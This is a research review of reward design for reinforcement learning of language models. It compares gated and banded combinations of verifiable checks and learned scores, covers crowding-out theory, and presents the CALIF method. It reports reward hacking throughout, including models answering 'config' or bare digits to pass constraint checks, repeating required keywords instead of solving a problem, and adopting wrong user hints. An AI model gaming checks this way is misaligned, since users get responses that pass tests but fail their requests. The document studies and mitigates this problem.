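A similar rule limits the length reward when the main task reward is below 0.5. A wrong answer to a maths problem therefore earns no credit for brevity, much as in the GDPO experiment. On instruction prompts, Bai and colleagues add the constraint check's score to the rubric score instead of using the check as a gate, so a response that breaks the word limit can still earn its full rubric score.

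LongCat-Flash didn't test the truncation rule separately, and the run also changed how the rewards were normalized and combined, so the gains in writing can't be credited to the rule.

### VeriGate: using the learned score only when every rollout fails

HERO uses the learned score in every group. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use it only in groups where the check has nothing to offer. Their learned reward is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. The gate works on the group:

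- If some rollouts pass and others fail, the check alone determines the advantages, as in ordinary GRPO.
- If all the rollouts fail, the process reward model takes over.
- If all the rollouts pass, the group contributes nothing.

In an all-fail group, each step gets credit for its own score and those of all the steps after it:

$$f_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} q_{i,k}\qquad\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{f_{i,j}-\bar f}{\sigma_f}$$

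Here $q_{i,k}$ is the score of step *k* in rollout *i*, $S_i$ is the number of steps, and $\bar f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of these sums over every step in the group. If a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, their sums are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. The idea is that a step deserves more credit if good steps follow it. Every token in a step carries that step's advantage.

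The normalization protects the advantages from some kinds of reward hacking. If the policy finds a phrase that raises all the sums for a prompt by the same amount, the advantages don't change. But when step scores run from 0 to 1, adding steps also raises the sums. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a four-step solution has a sum of 2, and the first step of an eight-step solution has a sum of 4. The normalization doesn't remove this difference, so the early steps of longer solutions get higher advantages.

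Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. These are averages for the smaller model, calculated from its scores on six maths tests:

| Reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Check alone, GRPO | 24.8 | – |
| Check alone, GRPO without dividing by the deviation (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6 | – |
| Process reward model, one score per response | 10.0 | 26.7 |
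| Process reward model, a score for each step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

In the column without the gate, the process reward model replaces the check entirely. With the gate, the two ways of using the model's scores differ by about one point, so the gate affects the result far more than the step-by-step credit does.

The benefit over the check alone is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Average scores rose from 24.8 to 27.8 for the small model and from 42.0 to 43.6 for the large one. The summary reports improvements of about 20% and 12% because it averages the relative gains on each test. Most of the small model's gain came from AMC. Dr. GRPO, which uses no learned reward, achieved more than half of that gain.

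A separate ablation mixed the two signals on every prompt by adding the check result, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, to the score of every step. Raising the weight brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy on GSM8K and AMC. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the two signals work better when used separately. This agrees with HERO's poor results for weighted sums, but adding the same number to every step is an unusual way to mix the signals and may have caused its own problems.

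VeriGate's gate opens to the learned score when every attempt at a prompt fails, which happens often. Before training, the small model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, the training set, and the large model on 41.7%. On a harder set, DAPO-MATH, the shares were 82.9% and 79.2%, so the learned score would supply most of the training signal there. That score comes from a process reward model and is also least reliable on those harder problems. It matched correctness reasonably well on MATH500 but poorly on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores.

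When every rollout gets the same verdict, the designs therefore behave very differently:

| Design | All rollouts pass | All rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Check alone | No update | No update |
| Hard gate | Learned score decides | No update |
| Bounded bonus or bands | Learned score decides | Learned score decides |
| VeriGate | No update | Learned score decides |

VeriGate's choice would be wrong for tasks such as the 300-word summary. A policy soon learns to stay under a word limit, and from then on nearly every group passes. The learned score could then help the policy write better summaries, but VeriGate would not use it. A hard gate would use the learned score in those groups but not for failures. It suits writing better, even though HERO gained more in maths from grading the failures.

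### The cost of a wrong rejection

All these designs rely on the check to sort the responses correctly. The designs that keep the learned score from overriding the check also keep it from correcting the check's mistakes. Suppose response C is actually right, but the checker rejected it because of its format. C has a learned score of 0.8, far above B's 0.3. Its advantage is −0.40 in the weighted sum, −0.78 with bands, −0.88 with a bounded bonus, and −0.97 with the hard gate plus a reward for passing.

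On hard-to-verify maths, the better rule-based checker missed about a third of the correct answers, and the strict one missed nine in ten. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that a brittle checker puts answers in the wrong reward band. HERO partly corrects for this by giving a rejected answer with a high learned score more reward than the other rejected answers. If the checker rejects the whole group, that answer gets a full-sized positive advantage, whereas under a hard gate the group would provide no training signal. If some answers in the group pass, that answer still ranks below all of them.

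Improving the checker seems safer than widening the bands until they overlap. Overlapping bands would let a strong learned score overturn the checker's verdict, but they would also let through some of the many wrong answers that reward models score highly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training on verdicts from a rule with training on verdicts from a language model that checks answers. A strong model-based checker mattered much more when the training answers were difficult to verify than when many were plain numbers. The best candidate checker, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 95.24% agreement on a benchmark of 168 cases.

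In HERO's own comparisons, a better checker with no learned score brought almost all of the improvement on the easy tests when the training problems were hard to verify. Training with the rule alone gave a score of 47.4. Replacing the rule with a 7-billion-parameter language model, prompted to give a yes-or-no verdict, raised this to 55.6, and HERO reached 56.8. On easy-to-verify training problems, where the rule made fewer mistakes, the language model did no better than the rule on the same tests (58.1 against 58.3), but HERO's bands still added about four points.

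## Why might rewarding what can be checked lower what cannot?

Gates and bands stop a learned score from overturning a check. Developers also worry about the opposite problem, called crowding out, in which training on checks makes responses worse in ways that no check measures. A quality left out of the reward might stay the same, so a decline needs an explanation. Economists worked one out for human employees in 1991.

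### Paying for the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills on the test.

In the economists' model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, at a personal cost that depends on the whole mix. The employer benefits from every task but has only noisy measures of some of them, and pays a fixed amount plus a rate for measured performance. Take two tasks, of which only the first is measurable, and a worker who doesn't mind risk. If the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay is

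$$\alpha_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The fraction comes from the worker's costs, and equals the effort withdrawn from the second task for each extra unit spent on the first. If both values are 1 and the worker withdraws 0.8 units, the best rate is only 0.2. But two tasks can also help each other. If each extra unit on the first task makes the worker add half a unit on the second, the best rate is 1.5, so the employer should pay more for the measured task than it is worth by itself.

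Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, that the contractor can move attention freely between the measured and unmeasured parts, and that a contractor on a flat fee will still do a reasonable amount of work. Under these assumptions, any bonus for speed draws all the contractor's attention to speed, so the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus.

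Language models resemble this worker only loosely. A response with a token limit has something like limited attention, since tokens spent on one thing can't be used for another. But effort is not a burden to a policy, and an update can improve two qualities at once. The contractor on a flat fee is also courteous out of a willingness to work, whereas a policy's unrewarded qualities come from earlier training and last until an update changes them.

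One of the economists' remedies is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Routing separates the rewards but trains a single policy, so training on one route can still affect behaviour on the others. Training separate specialist models follows this remedy more closely, at least until developers merge them.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument directly to AI. They assume that a model divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns to each, and that the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that, when the returns are alike, the model puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than is ideal. Suppose two equally important qualities share 100 units of effort and the evaluation covers only the first. If the returns follow a square root and the evaluation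 accounts for half of what drives the model, it puts 80 units into the first quality and 20 into the second, instead of the ideal 50 each.

This proof compares the model with an ideal, not with the same model before training. If training also tripled the budget, the second quality would get 60 units, well below the new ideal of 150 but more than the old ideal of 50. A quality can therefore improve during training and still be "under-invested" in the paper's sense. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a measured quality may also help an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer more accurate and more coherent. They argue that this reduces the shortfall without removing it, but they report no experiments.

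### What happens to attributes missing from the objective?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) leaves out the worker's costs and studies an optimizer that pursues an incomplete objective for as long as it can. In its model, a state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of each, but the objective includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses up more of a limited resource, which restricts how much of all of them is possible at once.

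If the optimization settles on a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the optimizer can score higher by taking resources from any that are still above their minimum. A second theorem shows that the total value to people eventually falls below any given level if extreme states are always either impossible or undesirable and an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

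The paper's example is a system that recommends content. People value its ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and effect on community well-being. Each has a numerical level, and the total value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The designers optimize only ad revenue and engagement quality. If those two start at 2 each and the other two at 6.78, the total is 17.6. Shifting resources towards the optimized pair first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four are at 5, and then lowers it. When the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality reaches its maximum, those two are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

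Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete objective can do good near the starting point if the objective includes the attributes on which resources currently do the most good, and if the optimizer wastes nothing. They suggest revising the objective as conditions change, or holding the omitted attributes constant. A KL penalty is roughly similar to the second idea, but it only limits how far the policy moves overall and doesn't protect any particular quality.

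The theorems apply only if the measured attribute can always increase. A pass/fail check has a maximum. A 200-word summary and a 299-word summary both pass a 300-word limit, and once every rollout passes, the check stops producing updates. Many policies also start training well short of their limits. NVIDIA's first Nemotron-Cascade models did, and rambling less helped them in both chat and maths. While a policy still has such improvements to make, one quality can improve without another getting worse.

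### A condition for when quality falls

A simple calculation shows when a check lowers quality, without assuming a limited resource. Suppose training only changes how often the policy gives each of its existing responses, multiplying the probability of a response by $e^{\eta c}$, where *c* is its check result:

$$p_\eta(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\eta c(y)}}{Z_\eta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting policy for one prompt, and $Z_\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\eta$ measures how strongly training favors passing responses. At $\eta=1$, training multiplies the probability of a passing response relative to a failing one by about 2.7. This formula also gives the optimal policy for a reward of *c* with a KL penalty of weight $1/\eta$, so it is a natural idealization of the training.

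As $\eta$ rises, each response's probability changes at the rate $p_\eta(y)\,(c(y)-\bar c_\eta)$, where $\bar c_\eta$ is the current pass rate. Responses that score above the average become more likely and the rest less likely. Multiplying by each response's quality *q* and adding up gives the change in average quality:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[q]=\mathbb{E}_\eta[qc]-\mathbb{E}_\eta[q]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[c]=\operatorname{Cov}_\eta(q,c)$$

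The rate of change is the covariance of quality and the check result among the policy's current responses. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a single-author working paper, derives the same identity for reweighted prompts instead of reweighted responses. For a pass/fail check with pass rate *p*, it becomes

$$\operatorname{Cov}(q,c)=p(1-p)\,(\bar q_{\text{pass}}-\bar q_{\text{fail}})$$

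so average quality falls if passing responses are worse on average than failing ones, and rises if they are better. Take four equally likely responses to a prompt with a word limit:

| Response | Check | Quality | Probability at the start | Probability at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 25% | 36.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 36.6% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 25% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 25% | 13.4% |

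The passing responses have an average quality of 0.4 and the failing ones 0.7, so the covariance is 0.25 × (−0.3) = −0.075. Average quality falls from 0.55 at the start to about 0.48 at $\eta=1$. With more training it approaches 0.40, the average of the passing responses, but goes no lower, because the check rewards responses 1 and 2 equally. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, by contrast, quality would fall to its minimum.

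If the quality scores of the passing and failing responses were swapped, the covariance would be +0.075, and the same training would raise average quality from 0.55 to about 0.62. Crowding out therefore depends on the sign of this covariance. When good responses tend to pass a check, rewarding the check also improves quality, even though the check doesn't measure it. *CorrGRPO* (2026), another method for combining rewards, allows for both reward components that improve together and ones that trade off.

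*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) contains a related result for training that imitates only successful responses, which corresponds to a very large $\eta$. When an imperfect test defines success, the benefit depends on the correlation between the advantages under the true goal and those under the test. In the example the correlation is −0.83, so imitating the passing responses lowers quality.

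### How much weight would the learned reward need?

Now add a learned reward that happens to equal *q* exactly, with weight *w*. The initial rate of change becomes

$$\operatorname{Cov}(q,c)+w\operatorname{Var}(q)=-0.075+0.0325\,w$$

so the weight must exceed about 2.3 to stop the initial fall. Even then, quality may fall later. At a weight of 2.5, average quality rises slightly, to 0.556 at $\eta=1$, then drops to 0.52 at $\eta=10$ and approaches 0.50. Response 2 has the highest total reward at that weight, and its quality is below the starting average. Quality keeps rising in the long run only if the weight is above 3.3, but then response 3 has the highest total and the policy learns to break the word limit. No weight can make the policy both pass the check and write better than response 2, because none of the four responses does. It would have to produce new ones.

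The weight of 2.3 partly reflects the different spreads of the two rewards. If each reward is first standardized within the group, as GDPO does, the condition becomes

$$w>-\frac{\rho_{qc}}{\rho_{qs}}$$

where $\rho_{qc}$ is the correlation of quality with the check and $\rho_{qs}$ its correlation with the learned score, assumed positive. A perfect learned reward would then need a weight above 0.83 in the example, so equal weights would be enough. If the learned score had only a 0.5 correlation with true quality, the weight would have to exceed 1.66.

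A developer could estimate these correlations before training by sampling responses from the starting policy, running the check and having people rate the quality. The developer would need to compare responses to the same prompt, because GRPO compares responses only within a prompt. Suppose 75% of responses to an easy prompt pass, with an average quality of 0.7 for passes and 0.9 for failures. On a hard prompt, 25% pass, and the averages are 0.2 and 0.4. Passing responses are worse by 0.2 on both prompts. But if the developer pools equal numbers of responses from the two prompts, passes average 0.575 and failures 0.525, because most passes come from the easy prompt. The developer would then wrongly expect rewarding passes to improve quality.

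### An experiment with traits that the reward ignores

Real updates change a network's parameters, and probabilities needn't change in exact proportion to $e^{\eta c}$. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use a more general formula that the biologist George Price derived for evolution in 1970. For any fixed measure *s* of a response,

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

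where $\omega$ is a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If a trait is more common among responses that become more likely, it spreads, whether or not the reward mentions it.

Researchers tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The prompts included a hint from a user, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. A control run had no hints. After 100 updates, the researchers gave each model 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how often changing the hint changed the answer.

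Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time later followed almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints. The check was accurate in every run, and the runs differed only in how often following the hint gave the right answer. However, copying a hint that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing among four options, so the result is closer to a learned shortcut than to a trait that happens to accompany good answers.

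A simulation in the same paper used a trait that had no effect of its own on the reward but was correlated with a hidden quality that affected it. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

Soubki and colleagues also followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on grade-school maths. Generally, features that were initially more active in correct answers became stronger, and those more active in wrong answers became weaker. Most of the change happened by steps 3 to 5, although accuracy kept improving. A feature's initial correlation with correctness therefore indicates the direction of its change better than the size.

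In both language-model experiments, the formula's estimates closely matched the measured changes. However, calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the formula accounts for a change that has already happened and doesn't forecast the next one. None of the experiments measured writing quality.

### Other causes of a fall

When writing gets worse in a run that uses checks, the missing reward for quality may be the cause, but at least four other causes can produce the same drop.

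The reward may include a quality score but give it too little effective weight. In a translation experiment, *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO gave more weight to the reward with the higher variance, so the policy exploited the readability score and neglected translation consistency. Both qualities were already in the reward, so adding another quality score would not have addressed the imbalance.

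An easier reward may also dominate early in training, as the length reward did in the maths runs by Liu and colleagues. A drop in quality at step 100 might then be temporary, or it might persist because the policy has stopped producing the responses it needed to learn the harder skill. Developers have to measure which reward is easier, because the policy can learn the simpler-looking one second, as it did with the format rule in the tool-calling run by He and colleagues.

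The mix of prompts can also matter, because a policy gets little training in writing well if few of its updates come from the learned reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes a reward with the wrong weights from one that measures the right things over too narrow a range of situations. A writing score that covers only a few kinds of prompt has the second problem.

Finally, updates on one kind of prompt can change responses to another because the policy uses the same parameters for both. Training on maths may make chat replies terse even though no chat reply was rewarded. The covariance between correctness and clarity among maths answers does not measure this effect. Researchers can still measure it with Price's formula by applying the formula to chat responses from the checkpoints before and after a maths update.

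### A test for crowding out

To isolate crowding out, researchers would need to train three copies of one starting model on the same prompts, with the same number of rollouts and updates. One copy would use only the check, another only the learned reward, and the third both. People, or a model that supplied none of the training reward, would then compare the copies' responses to new prompts, with no labels showing which copy wrote each one.

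| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Check only against the starting model | Does training on the check lower quality? |
| Both rewards against the starting model | Does the learned reward prevent the fall? |
| Both rewards against learned reward only | How much quality does adding the check cost? |
| Learned reward only against the starting model | Does this learned reward improve quality at all? |

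The last comparison, with a run that uses only the learned reward, helps avoid blaming the check for a fault in the reward model. If quality falls in that run too, the reward model has a problem of its own. The mixed run could also improve on the starting model, but by less than the run without the check. The check would then have reduced the improvement without making quality lower than it was before training.

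A further run could shuffle the check results among the rollouts for each prompt. The model would still be updated, but passing would no longer depend on what a response said. If quality fell as much as with the real check, the damage would come from updating the model at all rather than from what the check favours. Soubki and colleagues included a no-hint control for a similar purpose, and for each of three random seeds they also used the same training problems across conditions.

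Researchers could separate the other causes by repeating the mixed run with standardized rewards or a different share of prompts, and by testing the check-only model on tasks absent from its training. They would also need to measure quality throughout each run, because an easier reward may dominate only at the start. HERO's experiments compared a check, a reward model and a combination of the two, but the benchmarks measured only whether maths answers were correct.

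The test would need a fairly large sample. With 1,000 paired comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about three percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. When the check is a word limit, a judge might also mark the check-only model down for keeping to the limit, because reward models and model judges often favour longer responses. The judges should therefore see the limit, and the researchers should also compare responses of similar length.

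## What happened to writing quality when instruction checks were rewarded?

When researchers rewarded models for passing instruction checks, the effect on writing quality ranged from a large loss to none, depending partly on how well the model wrote before training. These experiments give the most direct evidence on whether checked rewards crowd out writing quality. For example, if a user asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, a program can check the emojis exactly, but only a reader can judge the explanation. Researchers can therefore reward only the emojis and measure both.

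### How programs check an instruction

Developers make training prompts by attaching constraints to ordinary requests. Each constraint comes from a template, such as "at most N sentences" or "include the keyword K". A short Python function then tests the response, for example by counting sentences, searching for a word or looking for bullet points. IFEval, the usual benchmark, has 25 such templates.

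Many models score well on those 25 and badly on anything else. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, therefore built IFBench, which has 58 new templates attached to 300 prompts. One of them asks for two declarative sentences for every question. The researchers also wrote 29 further templates for training, with no overlap with the test. When a prompt has several constraints, the reward adds up the results:

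$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the result for constraint *i* and $w_i$ its weight. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the response does what the user asked for.

### Higher compliance, lower chat scores

Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through SFT and preference tuning, with the constraint checks as the only reward. In a later run, they added a preference score. AlpacaEval 2 measures chat quality by having a model judge compare responses to everyday requests.

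| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| SFT and preference tuning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| The same, then constraint checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| The same, then checks with a preference score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not reported |
| Released Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |

The AlpacaEval score fell by 12.2 points, more than a third of its starting value and more than half of what preference tuning had added, though the paper describes the harm as slight. The judge had no part in the training reward, and the AlpacaEval prompts have no attached constraints, so the loss can't be explained by answers getting worse when they obey awkward instructions. The maths score barely moved, which counts against general damage to the model. This is crowding out, though the evidence comes from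 a single run without the shuffled-reward control that would settle the cause.

Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to the IFEval and IFBench prompts after removing the constraints from the prompts it saw. GPT-4.1 gave the untrained model higher ratings on both sets. This measure is harder to interpret because a model that obeys more often will get lower ratings even if it writes as well as the constraints allow. For example, a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will be a poor recipe no matter which model writes it.

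Some failures were much worse. For one prompt, the model had to work out how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, in a response with at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, four keywords and five uses of the word "interview". The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold and never attempted the problem.

The last row of the table shows the released Tülu 3's final stage, which mixed maths answers with constraint checks. It raised the model's AlpacaEval score by one point and its IFEval score by only 1.3. The quality loss appeared in the run that optimised much more strongly for constraints.

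### Adding a preference score

To protect quality, Pyatkin and colleagues added a score *S* from a general preference reward model:

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score over many responses. With one constraint worth 1 point, a response that satisfies it gets 2 if it is well written and 0.5 if it is poorly written, and any response that breaks it gets 0.

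The gate is looser when a prompt has several constraints, because a response needs to satisfy only one of them to qualify for the bonus. If there are three constraints worth 1 point each, a well-written response that satisfies one gets 2 points, while a poorly written response that satisfies two gets 1.5. Good prose can then make up for a missed constraint, as in a weighted sum. A fixed cut-off also works poorly with Bradley–Terry scores, because they aren't comparable between prompts.

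Adding the preference score recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval, but the model kept less than half of its gain on IFEval and about a quarter of its gain on IFBench. The mixed run also stopped after 1,100 steps and sampled 8 responses per prompt, while the paper's standard setup runs for about 2,000 steps and samples 16. Less training would by itself produce smaller gains in compliance and do less damage to chat, so the preference score may account for only part of the recovery.

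### NVIDIA's combined reward

Wang and colleagues had the same problem while training the first Nemotron-Cascade models. In early experiments, they rewarded the models only for passing constraint checks, and ArenaHard scores fell. They give no figures for these runs. They explain the drop with the familiar example of a summary with a 300-word limit.

For the two models that always reason before answering, they put a learned score behind the check:

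$$r_i=\begin{cases}1+\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\dfrac{s_i-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right) & \text{if response } i \text{ passes}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score from the 72-billion-parameter reward model used in RLHF, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. A passing response gets at least 1, and one with an average score gets 1.5. Standardizing within the group avoids a fixed cut-off, so the reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt.

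NVIDIA's reward gives the four rollouts from the earlier examples 1.76 for A, 1.31 for B, and 0 for C and D. The GRPO advantages are +1.27, +0.69, −0.98 and −0.98, so the update favours B, which passes the check with poor prose. Under the formula of Pyatkin and colleagues, if only A and C scored above the cut-off, the rewards would be 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, and B's advantage would be −0.15. Their formula discourages poor writing that passes, while NVIDIA's does so only when better passing responses raise the group mean above the poor response's reward.

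The third model could answer with or without reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran its instruction training without reasoning, expecting that this would leave less room to exploit the checks, and did not use the combined reward. These are the scores before and after the instruction stage:

| Model | Reward | ArenaHard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, always reasons | Check and learned score | 89.9 → 86.3 | 45.5 → 83.3 |
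| 14B, always reasons | Check and learned score | 93.1 → 90.2 | 56.2 → 81.3 |
| 8B, reasoning optional | Check, reasoning switched off | 90.1 → 88.0 | 50.1 → 90.4 |

These are small trade-offs. ArenaHard's judge, a version of GPT-4, was not the model that supplied the reward. But the table doesn't show that the learned score kept the losses small. That would take a figure for the same models trained on checks alone, and the smallest loss occurred in the model whose reward had no learned score. (Its ArenaHard score comes from reasoning mode, which the instruction stage didn't train directly.)

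The fall in IFEval during the preceding RLHF stage shows that a learned reward can crowd out constraint following too.

In NVIDIA's next project, which went back to checks alone, Yang and colleagues found that long training on constraints also made the model use more tokens than the tasks needed. They therefore gave zero reward to any response that reached the length limit before finishing.

### Measuring quality apart from constraints

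*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* provides the fullest measurements. It uses a program to check the constraints and a model judge to rate, from 1 to 10, how well the response answers the request. The judge sees only the request and the response.

The paper first tests leading commercial and open models, averaging quality ratings from three judges made by different developers. Models that satisfied more IFBench constraints tended to have lower quality ratings. Given only the request, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote little more than the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check but received a rating of 2.

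Comparing different developers' models can't show what caused the difference. The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its developers released checkpoints from before and after training on checked rewards. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but had lower writing quality. The training also included other tasks, so the instruction checks may not be the only cause.

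The controlled experiment used 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning, and the preference-tuned Tülu 3 model. They compared a check-only reward with a new method called CALIF, using the same settings for both. GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied none of the reward, rated the responses. These are averages over the five cases on IFBench:

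| Training | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Checks alone | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

When checks were the only reward, quality fell in all five cases. The judge isn't shown the constraints, so some of the drop could again come from obeying them. To test this, the researchers separated the prompts by whether the model passed the check before and after training. Quality fell by 2.05 points where the model had failed before and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 points where it had passed both times. In the second group, the model had already met the constraints with higher-rated responses before training, so the constraints themselves can't explain the drop.

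One prompt in that second group was to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The original model wrote a reasonable explanation, which was rated 7. After training on checks alone, the model answered only "config", which satisfied the constraint but was rated 1.

Writing quality fell most on prompts with constraints about individual words, where check-only training also improved compliance most. Responses to these prompts became much shorter. The covariance condition from the previous section may explain this, since a very short answer breaks few rules about words but is usually bad. In the experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues, word constraints also showed by far the largest gain of any constraint type in IFBench, with Tülu 3's success rate rising from 7.0% to 48.1%.

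Check-only training also tended to lower scores on three other instruction-following benchmarks, whose rubrics cover more than a program can check. It improved on the original model in 14 of 45 comparisons. On one of these benchmarks, Tülu 3's score for following format rules rose from 51.4 to 55.4, while its score for usefulness and factual accuracy fell from 58.9 to 50.0. The larger Qwen model, when allowed to reason, accounts for 6 of the 14 improvements, so the damage to broader instruction following isn't uniform.

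### The term missing from the reward

The diagnosis in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* starts from Bayes' rule. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* a response. The probability of a response given both the request and the constraints is

$$p(y\mid x,c)=\frac{p(c\mid x,y)\;p(y\mid x)}{p(c\mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so finding the most probable one means maximizing

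$$\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)$$

The first term measures whether the response satisfies the constraints, which the program checks. The reward leaves out the second term, which measures how likely the response would be if the user had made the same request without constraints. The word "config" scores perfectly on the first term and very poorly on the second.

An ordinary KL penalty doesn't fill this gap exactly, because it compares the policy with a reference model that sees the constraints as well as the request. It also penalizes every change, including the wanted ones. When the researchers raised the penalty on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model until quality returned to its starting level of 3.98, constraint satisfaction was 23.0, barely above the 22.2 before training.

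Bayes' rule is exact, but treating the second term as a measure of quality is an assumption. Language models often assign high probability to dull or repetitive text.

### CALIF: a bonus inside a likelihood range

The researchers measure the second term with the frozen model from before reinforcement learning. They show it the request alone, calculate how probable it finds each token of the response, and average the logarithms:

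$$\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A value of −1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 22% per token, and −5.9 to about 0.3%.

CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) then works in four steps.

1. Before training, the frozen model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone.
2. The same model scores both, each time seeing only the request. The first score becomes the lower bound $\ell_0$ and the second the upper bound $\ell_1$.
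3. During training, a program checks each new response and calculates *v*, the share of constraints it satisfies. The frozen model calculates its likelihood score $\ell$.
4. The response gets the reward

$$R=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ v+\alpha & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } v>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } v=0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

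with $\alpha$ set to 0.1. If the bounds come out in the wrong order, there is no bonus. The response gets *v* up to $\ell_1$ and zero above it.

Suppose the bounds for a prompt are −1.5 and −0.7, and three responses satisfy every constraint. A terse response at −5 gets a reward of 1, an ordinary one at −1.2 gets 1.1, and a highly repetitive one at −0.4 gets 0. Responses below the lower bound miss the 0.1 bonus because they look less like an answer than the old model's own attempt. The upper bound removes the incentive to produce predictable text.

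Tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model show that CALIF needs both bounds:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Likelihood score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks alone | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks plus a direct likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
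| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The direct bonus gave higher rewards to more likely text. It produced long, repetitive responses that the judge rated even lower than those from checks alone. Likelihood is therefore as vulnerable to reward hacking as any other proxy for quality, and CALIF works by not maximizing it.

The size of the bonus hardly affected writing quality, which stayed close to its starting level for every value of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1. GRPO's normalization may explain part of this. When the rewards for a prompt's responses differ only because of the bonus, the normalization cancels the bonus's size, just as it cancels a small weight in a sum of rewards.

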